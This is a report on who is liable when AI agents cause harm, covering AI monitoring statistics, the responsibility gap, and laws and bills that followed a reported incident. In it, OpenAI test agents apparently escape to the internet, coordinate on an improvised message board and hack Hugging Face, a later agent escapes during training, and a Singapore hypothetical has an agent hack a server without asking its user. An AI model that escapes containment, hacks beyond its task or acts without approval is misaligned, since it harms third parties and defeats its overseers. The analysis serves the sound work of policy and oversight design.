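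Different companies' systems can also fail together. The security firm Irregular ran hacking tests for both Anthropic and Meta, and a problem in its test environment gave models from both companies access to the real internet. One of Meta's models then hacked another company. Neither developer could have found the problem by comparing its model with its competitor's.

### Reviewing forty-five times as much code

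Anthropic is a clear example of how human review changes as AI systems take over the work. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to the IPO prospectus Anthropic filed in October. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that engineers increasingly "direct and review" this work and write less of it line by line. Code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

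An engineer who contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500. Reading that much at 300 lines an hour would take 15 hours, so engineers must be skimming some of the code, checking it with tests or leaving the review to other systems. The prospectus doesn't define a contribution or give the share of Claude's code that is used without human changes, so readers can't tell how closely people look at the code.

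Claude also reviews code and helps to automate safety audits, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% of faults get past both. But if the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses exactly the same faults, 10% still get through. For a model reviewing its own code, the figure is probably somewhere in between.

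Anthropic warned in an amended filing that its measurements arrive late, so it might detect a sharp acceleration in AI progress only after it had happened. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company does not expect that it could safely let Claude build successive generations of models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

### A million tasks a day

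Suppose a company's AI agents complete a million tasks a day and get one in 10,000 wrong, which is 100 mistakes a day. Four people, spending six minutes on each task, can check about 300 a day between them. If they choose tasks at random, they have only a 3% chance of seeing a mistake on a given day. They need 100 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and by then the agents will have made about 10,000. In the benefits office, where the manager could check one decision in fifty, the manager would have had the same 95% chance after 150 mistakes.

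An automated monitor can check every task. If it catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of correct tasks, it flags 90 real faults and 9,999 correct tasks a day, so people have about 10,100 cases to review. Reading them all would take 126 people. The table assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see.

| What people read | Cases a day | Real faults found a day, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
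| A random sample of all tasks | 300 | 0.03 |
| A random sample of the monitor's alarms | 300 | 2.7 |
| Every alarm | 10,089 | 90 |
| Every alarm, after cutting false alarms to 0.01% | 190 | 90 |

If the same four people sample the alarms, they have a 93% chance each day of seeing at least one fault, so they will soon learn what kinds of mistake the agents make, but they will still miss 97 of the day's 100 faults. Hiring another 122 reviewers would help less than the table implies, because only one alarm in 112 is real and people often overlook things that rare. Reducing false alarms would help much more than hiring, as long as it doesn't make the monitor miss more faults.

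The person in charge of such a system cannot vouch for every task, but can be expected to know how good the monitor is. Staff can test it with planted faults, as airports test their screeners, and repeat the test after every update. If they plant 1,000 faults, a measured miss rate of 10% is accurate to within about two percentage points. Planted faults cover only mistakes somebody has thought of, so staff also need to read some ordinary tasks and investigate complaints.

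The responsible person can also decide which tasks need approval before they take effect, how many alarms should suspend the agents automatically, and whether the remaining faults are tolerable. Even if someone reads every alarm, the monitor misses ten faults a day. If each of those faults cuts off a patient's medicine, the responsible person should not let the agents do the job unsupervised, and can fairly be blamed for letting them.

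### Matthias's responsibility gap

Blame is harder to justify when the person in charge has done all this and the system still causes harm that nobody expected. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, meaning that they know enough to predict what will happen and are able to change it. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict its behaviour and is responsible for its defects, while an operator who ignores the instructions is responsible for the misuse. When a machine learns, the maker and the operator may both be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

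Unlike Matthias's machines, most language models do not keep learning from every user, but their behaviour is still hard to predict. Hilbert cites an estimate that even GPT-4, now obsolete, could receive about 10⁶⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different inputs, so no developer could test them all.

Hilbert nevertheless rejects the conclusion. People chose what the system should optimise and what data to train it on, and a company decided to offer it to particular users with particular safeguards. A user then gave it an instruction, and somebody was able to respond to reports of harm. Hilbert would have courts trace these choices and divide liability according to how specific each person's intention was and how foreseeable the harm was.

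The best argument for this view is that people can often foresee how frequently a system will go wrong, even if they can't foresee in which cases. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, or 630,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their condition, but OpenAI knows that such people will use ChatGPT, so it can't treat a harmful conversation with one of them as unforeseeable. Similarly, vicarious liability makes a haulage firm pay for its drivers' crashes even though it does not know which drivers will crash.

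Hilbert's chain of choices is less useful for showing that anyone did wrong. One can trace almost any harm to an earlier human decision, and choosing to train a model to predict the next word is very different from intending what it later tells a particular user. He accepts that courts will have trouble dividing responsibility among many contributors, proving fault inside an opaque model and dealing with harms that appear only after release.

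The gap therefore seems real but narrower than Matthias thought. It concerns only blame, and only when the people involved took reasonable care. The law can still make a deployer pay, and a minister can still be required to explain. Morrisons was not at fault for the payroll leak, but the victims could blame Andrew Skelton. If a careful company's AI agent leaked the same data, they would have nobody to blame. People accept this after natural accidents, but they may find it harder to accept when somebody chose to deploy the system for profit. That is a reason to make the deployer pay without requiring a finding of guilt. The excuse of having taken reasonable care also gets weaker after the first leak, as Spadaro said of weapons that malfunction.

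### Which agent did it, and for whom

All of this assumes that the victim can find out whose agent caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the agent that approved the connection to the contractor.

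A milder version has already happened. The research organisation Transluce found that AI agents had made crude, apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Canada's national archives in May and June 2026. They behaved like agents Transluce had traced to OpenAI, but it could not confidently attribute these ones to OpenAI. Such cases could become common. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate by the research group Epoch AI that nearly two billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

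Even when investigators identify the agent, its parts may belong to several owners. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) describes an agent as a wrapper that sends requests to one company's language model and acts through other companies' tools. There may be no traceable link between its decision and any particular human. Burgess still holds the agent's owner ultimately responsible, because the agent need not have acted on what the model recommended. This is close to the Roman rule for shipowners. It spares the victim from working out which component failed, but the victim still needs to know who the owner is.

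*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing from maritime law to deal with AI agents whose owner is dead or untraceable. When a ship's owner is out of reach, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the people it has harmed. A court might likewise seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software. Seizing the money is more useful because an agent, unlike a ship, may have copies elsewhere. The paper recognises that the agent would need a stable address, such as an entry in a register, before anyone could sue it.

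Arbel and colleagues want to go further and have AI agents run companies of their own, each with identifiable human owners. Every act on the company's behalf would carry a digital certificate, letting anyone dealing with an agent trace it to those owners. An agent could still act without a certificate, but banks and suppliers could refuse to deal with it. Arbel and colleagues accept that companies will not adopt the scheme widely enough unless the law requires it.

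The companies would also own the money and computing power their agents need, to give the agents something to lose. This works only if penalties reach the agents whose goals led to the harm. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, no punishment will deter Betty. Arbel and colleagues expect agents with the same goals to gather in the same company, because sharing control with others would risk its assets, though no such company exists yet. Even if this prediction is wrong, tracing each act to a human owner would let a victim know whom to sue. But if the owner's liability stops at the company's assets, victims of a company with very little money would be no better off than those of the driver with £50,000.

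## Who must answer for AI systems under current rules and proposals

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. Hugging Face then knew whom to sue, and OpenAI had the money to pay, but it was still unclear whether anybody had broken the law. American lawmakers have since proposed several bills that would make someone pay or go to prison for such an attack. Other rules require organisations to put people in charge of AI systems or to let outsiders examine the systems.

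### Three warnings before the attack

The agents were taking a hacking test, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on the company's own systems. Agents that got stuck looked for answers on other companies' computers. Many continued after they had the right answer because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. An investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack (cited by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

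OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before that. The June alert in the table comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the rest from OpenAI's own account.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who later handled the July outage remained unaware of what this meant |
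| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using the board | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity had crashed an internal service | The security team rebuilt the service, which cleared the board as a side effect, and the tests resumed |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Staff began stopping the agents, eight days after they had got into Hugging Face |

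This resembles Blue Bell, where managers never passed news of the listeria tests up the chain. Under the Čelebići test for military commanders, much would depend on whether the May observation was available to the leaders, as the unread report on the colonel's desk was to him, or had stayed with the team that made it.

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as saying afterwards that he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The company then worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not sue. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) calls that a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. It is also a reason not to rely on victims' lawsuits alone, since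 a victim may value the relationship more than the damages it could win.

Prosecutors have a different problem, because the main American hacking law requires intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that existing law could leave nobody liable when an AI agent does something a person could be prosecuted for (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That goes a little far, because a victim can still sue for negligence, but they must prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm.

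### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about the airline's bereavement discount. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. This was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. According to the Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the airline told a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own words. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt about C$812.

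The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, although the case resembles vicarious liability. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have won, whereas under vicarious liability an employer is responsible for a driver's carelessness even if the employer was careful. A German court went further in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and rejected the defence that users could check them.

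Companies are also losing the defence that the AI system acted by itself. California's AB 316 bars it in civil cases, although Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* notes that defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) adds that an influential summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. If courts follow that summary, a company could not argue that its AI agent was acting for its own purposes, as Morrisons in effect argued about Andrew Skelton.

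In May 2026 a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a discussion paper with an example that is much harder to foresee than a wrong answer about a discount. A woman tells her personal assistant agent to book her a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it to get her data and leaks other people's. Its written reasoning shows that it would normally have asked her first, but went ahead because it judged that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

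The people whose data leaked would have to show that somebody owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused their loss. The woman only wanted to book a class, and the company that built the model had probably never heard of the server's owner. The evidence is in logs and code that the victims cannot see. An earlier Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, offers limited help. When a trading program made cryptocurrency deals at 250 times the market rate, the court looked at what its programmer had intended. That approach worked because the program always did exactly what it was coded to do, which is not true of the booking agent.

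Strict liability would spare the victims most of this. The Business Times article, by the technology chief of a Singapore government agency, objects that a company would then have no reason to test its agents, because it would pay the same for an accident whether or not it had tested them. But a company that tests its agents should cause fewer accidents and so pay less often, just as supervision saved the haulage firm money by preventing crashes. The objection is stronger when a company is too poor to pay for the harm.

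### Suing and charging the developers

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He accuses it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about safety. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out, and most of the 80 may not have been successful attacks. No court has tested these allegations.

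The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI companies. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each company, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than the penalties.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. Even if true, this is a weak defence against a claim of carelessness. In 1932 an American appeal court held tugboat owners responsible for lost barges because the tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, though most other tugs had none either.

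A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has also sued under California's computer-fraud law, and Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

Members of Congress want clearer rules about who is liable when AI systems cause harm. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Hawley wrote an earlier bill with Senator Dick Durbin (Mondaq, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*), and Senator Marsha Blackburn has a draft of her own (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft, which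 Stanciuc reports, is the strictest.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | In what circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Operators | They knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage |
| The same | Developers | They knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Mainly developers | The system is defective or lacks proper warnings; deployers are liable if they modify or misuse it |
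| Blackburn's draft | Developers and deployers, jointly | Both contributed to the harm |
| Trahan's draft | Developers | The system causes harm, even if they took reasonable care |

None of these was law as of Dickinson Wright's November survey. Any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

The Hawley-Murphy bill uses the phrase "had reason to know", as the statute of the Yugoslavia tribunal did. Under the statute, a commander had to have reason to know about the crimes to be liable, but under the bill a developer would only need reason to know what its agent could do. Large developers test their models for hacking ability, so a case would usually depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. If a developer avoided such tests and pleaded ignorance, a court could answer that similar models were known to hack.

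Murphy says the bill would threaten the heads of AI companies with prison. To convict an executive, prosecutors would need a way to decide who was responsible for the missing safeguard. The food and drug cases offer a test. Park's prosecutors had to show that he had the power to prevent or correct the violation.

Slabe proposes charging the company with an offence modelled on Britain's crime of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system had caused serious harm and that the company had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. This puts the burden of proof on whoever has the logs, as the original British banking rules would have done. Lawyers expected human rights objections to placing that burden on individual bankers, but those objections are weaker when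 the defendant is a company.

Slabe prefers his proposed offence to ordinary damages because a conviction condemns the conduct and can lead to court supervision or the withdrawal of a model. He rejects strict criminal liability because it would convict careful developers too. His proposal has the same weakness as the discounts for American companies with compliance programmes, since a court would have to distinguish real precautions from ones designed to look good at trial.

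The Trump administration also favours liability, mostly as an alternative to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". His argument is weaker because current law does not clearly make them liable for an attack that nobody intended.

### Customers who are "solely responsible"

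While legislators try to hold developers liable, some suppliers are passing the risk to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Vercel (2026), which hosts websites, now treats the actions of a customer's connected tools as binding on the customer, whether or not those tools use AI. Under Anthropic's terms for schools, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account and must warn users to check factual claims independently.

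Anthropic also tells customers how to supervise its model, Claude. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) notes that its new usage policy took effect on 12 November. In high-risk areas such as health, law and finance, the policy requires a person with the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*

One argument for making the customer responsible is that the customer chooses the task, gives the agent its passwords and spending limits, and may be the only one who can tell that a plausible payment is going to the wrong person. But this could repeat what the Post Office did when it made subpostmasters pay for errors in software they could not inspect. A customer who is solely responsible for an agent needs the protection that Fraser's ruling gave subpostmasters against a supplier concealing known bugs.

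A contract binds only those who sign it, so if a delivery company's AI agent leaks a stranger's medical records, the stranger can still sue the company or the developer. But their contract with each other may prevent the company from recovering its losses from the developer. The AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability.

### Developer, deployer or user

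Suppose 1,000 businesses use the same agent, and each has a 1% chance a year of an accident that does £100,000 of harm. The total expected harm is £1 million a year. The developer can halve the risk by spending £200,000 on better training. Each business can halve its own risk by spending £200 a year on tighter permissions.

| Who pays for the harm | Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Expected harm left |
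|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | Better training | £200,000 | £500,000 |
| Businesses only | Tighter permissions | £200,000 | £500,000 |
| Each pays for harm if it skips its own precaution | Both | £400,000 | £250,000 |

Both precautions are worth taking, but if a rule makes only one side pay, the other has no direct reason to take its own precaution. The businesses could offer to pay more for a safer agent, and the developer could require tight permissions in its terms. These bargains work only if the businesses can tell which agent is safer and the developer can check the permissions. The last rule in the table avoids this problem, but it depends on fault, so a court must be able to judge both precautions, and victims may get nothing if both sides were careful.

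The best argument for focusing on the developer is that only the developer can retrain the model, and one repair protects every customer. In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), Hawley compares AI developers with manufacturers, arguing that companies already have to pay when a faulty product hurts people. The comparison works well for a defect in every copy, but less well for harm that depends on the task and passwords a customer gave the agent.

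The deployer controls those, and it is also the party that a victim like Moffatt has dealt with and can easily find. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, argue that delegating work to AI does not reduce a company's duties. They recommend treating an agent much like an employee, by separating what it can technically access from what it has authority to do, and suspending it if it exceeds that authority. Under the AI LEAD Act, by contrast, a deployer that has not modified or misused the system could usually leave the case if the developer is available and able to pay. This would simplify lawsuits but give the deployer little reason to set tight permissions.

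Users should be responsible for wrongdoing they order. An agent that looks for security flaws may be unable to tell an honest tester from an attacker, and the developer may never see the request. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that lawyers and technology experts had difficulty with this case and with open-source models that several parties have modified. The original developer of such a model cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

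The dispute does not arise in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was developer, deployer and user. In less simple cases, the victim must first find out whose agent it was. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed that the government's standards agency develop ways to identify agents and whoever is behind them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations (Axios, *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing an independent register that ties every agent to an identified legal person.

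### People assigned to watch

The EU's AI Act requires people to supervise high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, before anything goes wrong. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Under Article 26, deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the systems and keep their logs for at least six months.

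These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed this year to delay them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

The person assigned to oversee the system is in much the same position as the Fitzgerald's officer of the deck, who ran the bridge while the captain slept. The company is in the captain's position, because the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of the deployer's worldwide turnover if the deployer breaks the rules. Requiring that the overseer have authority helps protect against making someone responsible in name only. A case manager who faces dismissal for departing from nH Predict by more than 1% would not have that authority in practice.

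The articles do not require deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch, as airports do by showing screeners images of fake weapons. Article 14 says overseers should be able to remain aware of their tendency to trust the machine too much. Awareness may not be enough, judging by the doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI.

Hacking agents of the kind that attacked Hugging Face mostly fall outside these two articles. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the most powerful models. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, monitoring that work and checking that it is adequate. The code suggests that a board committee oversee the risks and senior executives manage them.

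This is the closest thing in current AI rules to a British bank's responsibilities map. But regulators do not approve the executives or fine them personally for failing to take reasonable steps. The European Commission has been able to fine the company since August 2026. OpenAI promised to assign these responsibilities when it signed the code in 2025, about a year before the attack. Even so, the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what another team had seen in May.

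### State laws that stop at the company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027, and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. All three laws place duties on companies, and none makes a named executive personally liable. In 2025 New York's legislature passed an earlier version of the RAISE Act that required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but the final law follows California's more closely.

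Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million in California and New York. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so for them a first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

California requires large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, which is one safeguard that Blue Bell lacked. A quarterly report would have been too slow for OpenAI's agents, which went from their first unauthorised internet access to the attack in about six weeks.

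The duty to report to the state has a more serious gap. An analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, cited by Slabe, concluded that the new state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. California's definition of a reportable incident, for example, includes losing control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury, though it also includes some kinds of deception by a model. A regulator that hears only about injuries learns little from near-misses, which is why the British FCA has asked firms to report them.

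The case for holding only the company responsible is strongest after an accident with many causes. OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue, other people had designed it, and someone had decided how closely to monitor it. Holding the company responsible covers all of these failings, whereas a search for one guilty person might easily end with whoever was on call that day.

The case for naming an executive is that small fines paid by shareholders give no individual a reason to prevent the next accident. California alleges that another agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. The company detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. At the pace of the Hugging Face attack, an agent could take more than 300 actions in that time. An executive named in advance as responsible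 for stopping unsafe runs would have had a strong personal reason to have the alarm stop the run automatically. Florida's lawsuit against Altman assigns responsibility less precisely, because as chief executive he could have ordered such a change but, like a government minister, may not have known it was needed.

### Examiners whom the company lets in

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any American state. An annual audit comes much sooner than the one Spinola faced after 28 months, but the auditor still depends on records made months earlier. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would help by requiring developers to preserve records of certain incidents, including model weights, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a dangerous model,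 with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

Auditors also need oversight, and after Enron, Congress created a regulator for them. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have the Department of Commerce oversee the organisations that audit AI developers, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, notes that the bill would also override, for three years, state laws on developing AI models, which could delay the Illinois audits.

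Anthropic has circulated its own AI safety bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and have 72 hours to report any imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill. The government could then block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack fell far below those thresholds. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill.

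For now, federal AI policy relies on voluntary promises. Under an accord signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The White House set a deadline of 31 December for both. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, as Enron hired Arthur Andersen. NPR describes the agreement as nonbinding. The administration calls it "morally binding", to which Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that a company could stop being morally bound.

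Some developers have given outsiders much closer access. In October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can publish independently on the subjects they have agreed to examine, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

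These examiners might have noticed the message board in May. Staff who work inside a company can compare what different teams know, whereas an annual auditor mostly sees what the company has written down. These examiners can also tell the public things that a bank examiner must keep confidential.

But a bank examiner works for a regulator that can restrict the bank's business, and the bank cannot redact what the examiner tells that regulator. METR can only publish its findings, and even narrow redactions can remove a lot from them. In METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers advance faster. That may be a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a government regulator could have read it in confidence. OpenAI's right to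 request delays could matter even more after an accident, when other companies need to know quickly whether the same agents have been in their systems.
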